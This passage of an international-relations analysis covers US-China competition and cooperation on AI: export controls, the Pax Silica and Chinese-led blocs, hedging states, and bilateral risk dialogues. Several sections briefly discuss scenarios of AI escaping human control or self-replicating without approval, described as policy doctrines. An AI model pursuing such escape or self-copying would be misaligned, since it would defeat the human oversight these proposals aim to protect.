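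The same people nevertheless gave a median estimate of 33% for the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, although the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. They may not have had extinction in mind, since most put the chance of AI causing it within 50 years below 1%. An official who expects some loss of control but thinks humanity will survive it has much less reason to make concessions to China than one who expects it to wipe out humanity.

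More of the specialists supported cooperation than thought it would work. Some 61% favoured arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons, and 10% opposed them. But international coordination ranked last among the ways of preventing a catastrophe that they rated, with 44% considering it effective. More than half (54%) expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected AI to lower it. The survey did not use a random sample, was funded by the Future of Life Institute, and has no Chinese counterpart.

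Chinese and Western scientists have described the common threat more plainly than any government has. In March 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, among others, signed a statement at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes its opening, "Humanity again needs to coordinate to avert a catastrophe". The signatories proposed, among other red lines, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, and that none should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.

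The signatories did not represent their governments, though some of the Chinese scholars who hold such views advise the Chinese government. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, collects these scholars' statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). They include a call by Xiao Qian of Tsinghua in April 2025 for the two countries to build trust and address AI's "existential risks". Because MIRI was looking for promising signals, the collection shows that such views exist in Beijing but not how common they are.

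An unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, and Tsinghua's security centre has met since October 2019. Its participants have concentrated on the danger that military AI might malfunction or provoke the other side and start a crisis neither wants, a danger that exists only because the United States and China are rivals. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson sets out ways to decide which of these crises to address first, and Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Sun Chenghao reply. Sisson and Sun agree that nobody can yet calculate how probable such crises are. Kahl also says the two countries share an interest in addressing two dangers unrelated to military rivalry, terrorists with AI-designed weapons and a loss of control over frontier models.

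Kahl sees the obstacles to an agreement as largely technical. An observer cannot tell a drone that uses AI from one that does not, so checking compliance could require intrusive access. Sun argues that technical schemes will fail without political trust and restraint in the arms race. If Kahl is right, better inspection methods might be enough for an agreement, whereas Sun's view implies that the rivalry would have to ease first.

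### What leaders say, and to whom

At the September 2026 summit, Xi Jinping called for keeping AI under human control. Taken literally, this is about a common threat, but Xi was a guest making opening remarks to his host and had reason to sound conciliatory. Earlier that month, Donald Trump said that "Whoever wins with AI wins," which, taken literally, is about a rival's capability. But he was answering reporters and, as ABC News reports, playing down the need to slow AI's progress.

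In a speech in New York on 10 November 2026, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, presented AI as a reason for the United States and China both to cooperate and to compete. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he spoke of guarding against shared risks, exchanging ways to test advanced models before release, and keeping "human judgment firmly in command", but also said that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Bessent was about to travel to China with Trump and was addressing an organisation that promotes good relations between the two countries. He therefore had an incentive to emphasise the shared risks, which makes his insistence on competition more informative.

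A leader's speech to his own officials is better evidence of his views than a summit speech. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and called for early warning and emergency response. He also called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software. Party media published only a summary, which the party also writes for the public. Even so, the call for self-reliance matches Beijing's spending, and the concern about risk matches the later framework that lists loss of control among AI's core dangers.

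Public fear of AI does not reliably influence policy in Washington. Although most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### What the strategies name

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which, according to RAND, opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan includes a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. It also calls for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, on the grounds that the armed forces cannot rely on systems nobody understands. It treats loss of control mainly as an obstacle to using AI, and rivalry with China as the reason to move fast. Joe Biden had also stressed keeping AI away from adversaries such as China, according to Pew.

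China's leaders talk most about being shut out. Xi presented the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026, as an answer to the Global South. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes the organization's aim as making AI a public good for everyone. The implied threat is a government that would keep AI to itself. But China's 2017 development plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, so Beijing objects to an American monopoly while pursuing its own lead.

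Other governments put less weight on either fear:

- Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, which come mostly from criminals and terrorists.
- The European Union's 2025 code of practice for companies that build powerful models names loss of control as one of four systemic risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its investment plans stress dependence on foreign suppliers, many of them American.
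- India's governance guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control among several risks but adopt the principle of "innovation over restraint".

Governments seem to agree on which dangers to test for. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes the Shanghai AI Lab, the Emirati company G42 and the EU as converging on the same few extreme dangers. But testing its own models puts a government at little disadvantage to a rival, and a government that feared only Chinese hackers, or only American ones, would want to run many of the same tests.

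### Systematic readings of the texts

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analysed 25 American texts from government, scientific organisations and the press, using 30 codes to label the content of each passage. They found that some government bodies described AI as a threat, with an enemy and a demand for urgent action, while others described it as a risk to be regulated and monitored. Scientific organisations mostly presented AI as a danger to all humanity, which is an attempt at macrosecuritization.

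In their coding, passages about adversaries overlapped with the militarisation code 18 times and with the regulation code once, while passages about catastrophe overlapped with regulation 19 times and never with militarisation. This is what one would expect if each perception of the threat came with its own policy response. But the two researchers chose the texts, and they submitted the article in November 2024, before Trump returned to office. Their main example of risk language is Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has since revoked.

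*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares 44 American and Chinese documents and grades their agreement on each risk as strong, moderate or weak. The two sides overlap on topics such as transparency and the reliability of AI systems. The study was meant to find topics for dialogue, so it discusses only strong and moderate agreement and cannot show how much the disagreements outweigh it. Two governments can also want reliable AI for unrelated reasons.

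### Three doctrines

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* groups expert opinion by what experts expect AI to become. Under the *dominance doctrine*, the first state or company to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage. AI systems would take over AI research, so even a small lead would keep growing, and the leader could use it to develop weapons that cheaply disable its opponents' defences. Under the *extinction doctrine*, people lose control of superintelligence, which probably leads to human extinction or permanent subjugation. Under the *replacement doctrine*, AI takes over much of the work people do and may concentrate wealth or spread manipulation, but it doesn't produce a war-winning weapon or end humanity.

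The first two doctrines both predict superintelligence soon and accept that people could not regain control of it once they had lost it. They disagree mainly about whether anyone will learn to control such a system before someone builds it. Evidence on that question could therefore lead a government to fear the technology instead of its rival, even if its opinion of the rival stayed the same. Believers in the replacement doctrine disagree with both camps about how powerful AI will be, so proof that superintelligence is hard to control would not change their views much.

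Andrea Miotti, a co-author of the paper, leads ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. The paper concedes that many experts hedge across the categories. Governments hedge too, but what they stress allows a rough judgement.

| Government | Danger its officials stress | Closest doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A rival's lead, and misuse for hacking or weapons | Dominance |
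| China | Containment and exclusion, with loss of control as a stated risk | Replacement, with some of the extinction doctrine's language |
| Britain | Criminals, terrorists and hackers | Replacement |
| European Union | Unsafe products, manipulation and foreign dependence | Replacement |
| India | Misuse, and losing the benefits of AI | Replacement |

No major government has adopted the extinction doctrine as the basis of its policy. The United States is also harder to place than its rhetoric suggests. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the administration's approach in 2026 as voluntary, focused on security and putting adoption first. A government that fully believed the first to build superintelligence would rule the world would be unlikely to leave development to private companies or let Nvidia sell advanced chips to its main competitor.

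A government that holds the replacement doctrine may not see AI as much of a threat, either as a common danger or as a rival's capability. It would treat AI as an industry, and its dealings with other countries would look like trade policy.

### Executives who warn of both

The heads of American AI companies have endorsed both the extinction doctrine and the dominance doctrine. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China". When he announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was also slowing down that month, wrote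 that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness".

Someone can consistently hold both beliefs by thinking that AI is dangerous in anyone's hands and more dangerous in a rival's. But the combination also suits an AI company, because the danger makes its product sound powerful and the rival gives officials a reason not to restrain it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument about rivals to at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a privacy scandal, warned that restricting American work on technology like facial recognition would mean falling behind China. Self-interest does not explain everything, though, since warning of extinction invites regulation and a slowdown would cost the company money.

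Executives probably drew on an existing American fear of China rather than creating it, since RAND found that people who knew little about AI were about as worried by a Chinese lead as people who knew a lot. Their companies may have had more influence on officials, who rely on them for information about what the most advanced models can do.

Listeners in Beijing can take their warnings differently. Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do partly as a caution about the technology, but Zhou Hongyi and Chen Yixin treated Mythos as an American capability that China had to answer.

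## The blocs formed around AI

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since 2022, and since December 2025 it has led Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains. China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. These efforts differ greatly in how much they require of the governments involved, although all of them look like balancing at first sight.

### Export controls

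In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia, which designs most such chips, made weaker versions for Chinese buyers, and a year later the department lowered its limits to cover those too. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips use in large amounts. Japan restricted exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Dutch government tightened its own export rules that year.

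The controls cost American companies sales. When Washington blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company wrote off $4.5 billion in one quarter. Washington reversed the decision within months, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. In December Trump agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% share. Beijing was more consistent. Its regulators discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 even after Washington had allowed it, accepting less computing power now to build up a domestic chip industry.

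The latest American rule covers data centres outside China, where Chinese laboratories that could not import Nvidia's best chips had been renting them. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to these chips abroad. The rule will also hurt third countries. Malaysia, for example, hosts large data centres with Chinese customers, and their owners may have to choose between those customers and American chips.

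Even so, the controls do not show that a coalition has formed, since Washington wrote the first ones alone and then pressed others to follow. They also may not be a response to a threat, because the United States is ahead of China and would write much the same rules if it simply wanted to keep its lead.

A rule that the Biden administration published in January 2025 would have based countries' access to AI chips on how close they were to the United States. Eighteen close partners would have had nearly free access, China and a few other states none, and everyone else a quota. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Pax Silica, which followed seven months later, groups countries differently. Five of its first ten members (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) would have had quotas under the rule, while Canada, Denmark and France,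 which were among the 18, have not signed its declaration.

### Pax Silica

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington in December 2025, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington research group ITIF. The initiative covers what AI physically depends on, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres.

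Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, described it to the Hudson Institute in January 2026 as an "economic security coalition". Its stated purpose is to reduce dependence on supplies that someone, in practice China, might cut off. In October 2025, two months before the launch, Beijing announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, then suspended them as part of a truce with Trump. No alarming AI incident preceded the launch, and the timing suggests that Pax Silica was a response to China's hold over raw materials more than to any advance in Chinese AI.

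The group grew quickly. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed in January 2026 and India in February. Sweden, Finland, Norway and the Philippines joined in the spring. Ten more members, including the European Union and Germany, joined around the time of a Washington summit in June. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. Other counts differ slightly, depending on how they treat the EU; the Netherlands, which at first took part without signing; and Taiwan, which attends but is missing from most lists.

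At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A government worried mainly about losing control of AI would not usually ask its partners to regulate less.

The most detailed text so far is the San Francisco Declaration. Ten countries signed it on 15 November 2026, in the same week as the American and Chinese leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. They were the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the Emirates. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) summarises the State Department's release, which presents the pact as a defence of supply chains for "Super Intelligence". The signatories agreed to protect two sorts of asset:

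- **Sensitive technologies**, meaning goods, software, materials and know-how that would give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage, or economic leverage, if it stole or acquired them.
- **Critical infrastructure**, such as ports, power grids, communications networks and logistics platforms, where disruption or hostile control could do serious harm.

They also proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, on adopting AI across the economy, on supply chains, on "safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs, and on security and resilience. The last group could in principle address dangers from AI systems themselves, but the dangers listed in the declaration are all actions by people and governments, such as theft, coercion and market distortion.

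Members owe one another little under the declaration. It calls on them to enforce their own national rules more strictly, and Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports proposals for a $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and raises doubts about who will pay and who will check the results. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign within a week of the ceremony, but Bureaucracy Times still counted ten signatories on 3 December.

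Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists the usual criticisms of the initiative: it is non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and missing obvious partners such as Canada and Mexico. Bean still considers it the best-placed group of its kind. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) treats it as a coalition to compete with China and discusses whether it will work.

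Pax Silica is hard to place on Papageorgiou and colleagues' scale of balancing. It excludes China, which would put it in their highest grade with AUKUS, but it consists mostly of policy coordination, which they put in the lowest. It is still a bloc, though so far its members have not had to give up much to belong.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed its organization on 26 July 2025, almost five months before Pax Silica began, so the proposal cannot have been a response to Pax Silica. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the agreement sets up an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and steers AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction"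 for all humanity.

The body's main functions are modest and technical. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by an association of post-Soviet communications agencies, lists them as aligning technical standards, making systems work with one another and supporting open-source software. Safe and trustworthy AI is among the objectives, but none of these functions involves inspecting laboratories or limiting what anyone may build.

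Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. On 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry told reporters that 38 countries were founding members, that China had been the first to ratify the agreement, and that the organization would focus on practical help for the Global South. Xinhua's report on the briefing quoted the ministry as saying that China was still working to get the body running.

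One can read the organization as a balancing bloc, an open body or a bid for influence. The first reading rests mostly on its membership. Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba are all under American sanctions and have good reason to want a counterweight. But Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam trade heavily with the United States, and the organization's stated functions don't include denying technology to Americans or committing members to act against them. Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download, including Americans.

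China prefers the second reading. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the American group an "exclusive small circle" and accuses it of blockading the AI supply chain. The contrast with China's own group is fair as far as entry rules go, since Beijing welcomes new members and has invited Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica. But China risks little by being open as long as the United States has no wish to join.

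The third reading explains the most. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* (Milev, 2026) argues that the organization does not need formal authority to shape how the world uses AI. A country that trains its officials on Chinese systems and writes its rules around Chinese standards will find it expensive to change supplier, whatever the treaty requires. *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* (Hao, 2026) describes the benign side of the same effect, in which compatible standards and wider access to technology make AI cheaper to adopt in Asia. If influence is the aim, open membership makes sense because each new member makes the standards more useful to the rest. This influence could still hurt the United States by reducing the number of states it can recruit, which is close to what scholars mean by soft balancing.

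### Who belongs where

The table combines both sides' membership lists as of November 2026. Reports name nearly all of the Chinese-led body's members outside Africa.

| Region | Pax Silica only | World AI Cooperation Organization only | Both | Neither (examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Britain, Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Sweden; the EU | Belarus, Georgia, Russia, Serbia | | Denmark, France (the EU signed Pax Silica) |
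| East and South-East Asia, Pacific | Australia, Japan, Philippines, Singapore (weighing a Chinese invitation in September), South Korea | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Vietnam | | Taiwan (attends Pax Silica) |
| South and Central Asia | India | Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Kazakhstan | |
| Middle East | Israel, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Iran | | |
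| Americas | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay, United States | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Venezuela | | Canada, Mexico |
| Africa | | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and ten founding members | | |

Existing alliances explain about half of Pax Silica's membership. Of its 25 countries other than the United States, 13 are in NATO or have a defence treaty with Washington in the Pacific. None of the Chinese-led body's named members has either tie. China has a defence treaty only with North Korea, so treaties cannot explain who joined its organization. Membership in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic forum that China and Russia lead, explains this much better, since all ten members except India have signed.

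Trade dependence on China explains little about which bloc a country joins. China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea, Australia and Chile, and all four are in Pax Silica. Chile sends China a larger share of its exports than Brazil does, yet Chile joined the American group and Brazil joined the Chinese one. Domestic politics may explain that difference. All six Latin American countries in Pax Silica had conservative governments on good terms with Trump when they signed, while Brazil had a left-wing president.

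### Fear of China as an explanation

Of the fourteen countries that share a land border with China, only India and Kazakhstan have joined Pax Silica, the American group. At least eight, including Kazakhstan, have signed up to the Chinese-led organization. If states joined these groups because China threatened them, its neighbours should have been the most eager to join the American one.

The pattern is similar in the South China Sea, where China's claims overlap with those of the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei. China also fought a war with Vietnam in 1979. All four countries have reason to fear China on Walt's factors of proximity, offensive power and perceived intentions. Only the Philippines, the only one with an American defence treaty, joined Pax Silica. The other three joined the Chinese-led body.

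Walt's theory allows for this, since he expected weak states next to a strong one to give in more often when no ally would protect them. But then whether a state has a protector explains most of its choice, and fear adds little. Vietnam's signature may not be a case of giving in, because Hanoi has long kept good relations with both powers.

India is the best case for the theory. It borders China, lost soldiers in their 2020 border clash, and has stayed out of the Chinese-led AI body even though it belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. It also has no alliance with the United States obliging it to take sides. But trade is another plausible motive, because India signed the Pax Silica Declaration a few weeks after agreeing a deal that cut American tariffs on its goods.

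Power, the remaining factor, explains the blocs less well on its own, because the richest countries and most of the world's chip industry have sided with the leader in AI.

### Chips, investment and market access

Schweller's idea of bandwagoning for profit fits many of the partners that have no particular reason to fear China. Twelve of the 25 partners have neither a NATO nor a Pacific treaty with the United States, and most of those twelve are far from China and have no serious dispute with it.

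The Gulf states are the clearest example. They have cheap energy and money to invest, and they want American chips for their data centres. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also reports that Washington relaxed its chip curbs for the Emirates after their support in the conflict with Iran. The threat the Emirates face comes from Iran, much as Egypt, in Walt's study, wanted Soviet weapons because of Israel.

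Others have been open about their economic aims. The European Commission gave security as one reason for joining, but its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) also promises new opportunities for European business. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) describes a June summit where officials from at least two dozen countries met investors and technology executives to seek partners and investment. The Philippines is to get a 4,000-acre industrial zone for electronics. A Philippine official said the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for diplomatic immunity for its staff, which Helberg denied. Protesters opposed the project again when Trump visited Manila in November.

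Beijing also offers benefits. Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI research projects over the next five years, along with training and cooperation centres for developing countries. Pakistan presented its membership as a way to help close the global AI divide, according to Geo News' *Pakistan joins global AI cooperation body as founding member* (2026). An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". This may be why 13 African countries are in the Chinese-led body and none is in Pax Silica.

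Some members may have joined out of fear and others for investment. Japan and South Korea might have joined an American supply-chain group without any inducement, but Paraguay probably would not have. Members' motives should become clearer when following Washington means losing business. States that joined out of fear should still restrict sales to China, while those that joined for investment should distance themselves once the investment stops or China offers more. The remote-access rule may provide an early test, because data centre owners in the Gulf and South-East Asia must turn away paying customers to comply.

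### States that hedge

*Hedging* means keeping useful ties with both rivals to avoid depending on or antagonizing either. It differs from neutrality because a hedging state may cooperate closely with each side. It is also less burdensome than balancing, which may be why so many governments prefer it.

Kazakhstan signed the Chinese-led agreement in July 2026, three weeks after signing the Pax Silica Declaration. As of September, it was the only country in both groups, according to *新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026) ("Singapore Considers Joining China-Led AI Organisation"), from the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒. Kazakhstan borders China and Russia and has minerals that the United States wants, so it has something to gain from all three.

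Singapore's choice is harder. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026) reports that the government was considering China's invitation in September alongside its wider relations, and that South-East Asian states had no common position on either group. Teo, the minister responsible, stressed that companies would suffer if standards diverged. 商傳媒 quotes two scholars who saw advantages in joining. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore thought it could give the country more say over standards if the organization worked independently. Miguel Alberto Gomez thought it would bring technology that Singapore could not develop itself and reduce the country's reliance on the United States.

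Countries can hedge this way only as long as both powers allow it. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Washington was preparing to warn more than a dozen countries that they would lose their place in Pax Silica if they joined the Chinese framework. Beijing says it opposes forcing countries to take sides. If Washington carried out the threat, membership would become much better evidence of alignment than it is now, because joining one framework would mean giving up the other. The threat might also backfire, since a government that wanted only good relations with both sides could decide that the less demanding partner was safer.

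### Do America's friends balance against it?

In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* (Foreign Policy, 24 January 2026), Walt applied his theory to his own country, asking whether formerly friendly states were at last beginning to balance against a "rogue America". For a century the United States had provoked surprisingly little opposition for the world's strongest state, Walt argued, because most major powers saw it as a valuable ally. He blamed the Trump administration for putting that at risk. He quoted Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, who had told the World Economic Forum that countries caught between the great powers could compete for favour or combine "to create a third path with impact".

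Walt wrote soon after Trump had threatened eight European countries with tariffs over Greenland, a Danish territory that he wanted the United States to acquire. If states align against whoever threatens them, those eight should have moved away from Washington. Britain had already signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Sweden, Finland, Norway and Germany signed by the end of June, and the Netherlands, already a participant, joined. Denmark and France did not sign individually, although the EU did. Denmark's territory was at stake, and France has a long tradition of keeping its distance from American leadership.

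Two abstentions are weak support for Walt. After his article appeared, 16 countries and the EU signed, so on AI supply chains America's friends have moved closer to it in a year when it treated them roughly. They may still consider China the greater threat, or they may have signed because a non-binding declaration was an easy way to placate Trump. They may also have had little choice, since a country that runs its AI on Nvidia's chips cannot easily join a coalition against the state that licenses their export.

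Allies also depend on American companies for access to the strongest models. When Anthropic finished its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, most of them American companies. Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test it, but most governments had no such arrangement, even though Mythos could find flaws in software their own banks used. An ally without access can ask for it, build its own model or use a weaker one. China's best open models are only some months behind the leading American ones, and a supplier cannot withdraw a model that a user has already downloaded, so for some purposes a Chinese model may leave a country more independent than an American one.

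Concern about access to American AI has not kept partners away from the United States. Nine of them signed the San Francisco Declaration seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos. The Times of Oman reports, however, that they underlined the importance of "mutually beneficial access" to new technologies. The request is reasonable because American companies might keep their best systems to themselves, and the United States would have had less reason to include this language if it had written the text alone.

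So far the middle powers have sought independence mostly by spending at home. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for large AI computing centres. India's national programme subsidises computing power for its researchers and start-ups, and in October 2025 South Korea said it would obtain more than 260,000 Nvidia chips. These programmes reduce reliance on American laboratories because they would let a country train its own models, but they mostly run on American chips and so deepen reliance on American hardware. They are therefore not simply a way of balancing against Washington.

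### Cheap signatures and costly programmes

Member counts make both groups look stronger than they are. The Pax Silica Declaration is not binding, and a government that loses interest can stop attending. The Chinese-led agreement is formally a stronger commitment because members have to ratify it as a treaty, but it commits them to little beyond talking about standards. Paraguay and Japan each count as one signatory of Pax Silica, although Japan makes chipmaking equipment and materials that the world could not quickly replace. If China persuaded Japan to leave, the group would lose far more than if all six Latin American members left.

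The membership lists of Pax Silica and the Chinese-led body don't show why governments joined or what they do outside the groups. The Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking machines long before Pax Silica existed, and Taiwan, which any coalition against China would need, is usually missing from Pax Silica's list. India has not joined the Chinese-led body but belongs to other groups with China. A government can also sign to please one power and keep doing business with the other.

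Spending levels support Parent and Rosato's argument that great powers balance mainly by building up their own strength. The proposed Pax Silica fund is $250 million. The third round of China's state semiconductor fund, set up in May 2024, is nearly 200 times as large, at 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for the domestic industry. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that China has since built the world's fastest supercomputer using only its own chips, as one would expect if it had stopped counting on foreign supplies.

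The comparison is inexact because governments hope private investors will add to the Pax Silica fund, and Pax Silica's members also spend money nationally. It also leaves out the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies invest in AI for commercial reasons. But even without the two groups, China would still be building its own chips and the United States would still be trying to stop it from buying better ones.

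## What rivals and the wider world have agreed on AI risk

The United States and China lead rival groups on AI, but they have also made agreements with each other about its risks, and both take part in some wider bodies. None of these arrangements limits what anyone may build. They differ in how precisely they define a government's duties and in how much a government would reveal or give up by fulfilling them.

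### Washington and Beijing before 2026

At a meeting in California in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round while Biden was president.

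In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower agreement. Both governments reported that the two had affirmed the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States gave up nothing, because it had already adopted that position in 2022, and no leader has an obvious reason to let software start a nuclear war. Neither government can check that the other keeps the promise, because states closely guard their procedures for ordering a nuclear strike. That matters less than usual because, as with the 1963 hotline, neither side would gain much by cheating.

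### The 2026 summits

Trump's second term began with a trade war with China, which the two governments suspended in October 2025. He and Xi then planned to visit each other in 2026, and Trump went to Beijing in May, a month after Anthropic finished Mythos. The delegations planned a protocol of best practices to stop criminals and terrorists from exploiting the strongest models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026).

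China was the first to formally announce a continuing dialogue on AI. On 17 May the White House published its summary of Trump's visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House had not yet formally announced the talks, although Trump and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had informally confirmed them.

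The United States and China have held at least one session of their AI dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. According to an AFP report, eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026), economic officials used those meetings to discuss a communication channel for AI concerns.

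Xi's state visit to Washington followed a few days later, from 23 to 25 September. China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts the AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents seventh, after tariff cuts and drug enforcement. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders.

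Each government published its own account of these meetings, and the accounts differ.

| Question | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| What is the forum called? | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| When is the next exchange? | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| What will officials discuss? | Risks and benefits, including, according to Bessent, testing before release and human control | Risks and benefits |
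| What did the presidents agree about AI in Shenzhen? | Humans must take part in major military decisions | No specific safety mechanism, though Xi called for AI to stay under human control |

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both September texts. The oddest difference between them is the name. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Trump prefers the new term for the whole technology, but to researchers it makes the forum sound as if officials had met to discuss losing control of superintelligence.

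The disagreement over a word suggests that the two sides wrote separate summaries rather than signing a common text. If so, neither can hold the other to an agreed wording. Their accounts differ more on the agenda, and the most specific plans for it come from Bessent alone.

### An alert channel without a definition of an incident

In a speech summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), Bessent described the channel as a way for either country to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. Berkowitz wrote in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. As of mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had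 yet said who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert.

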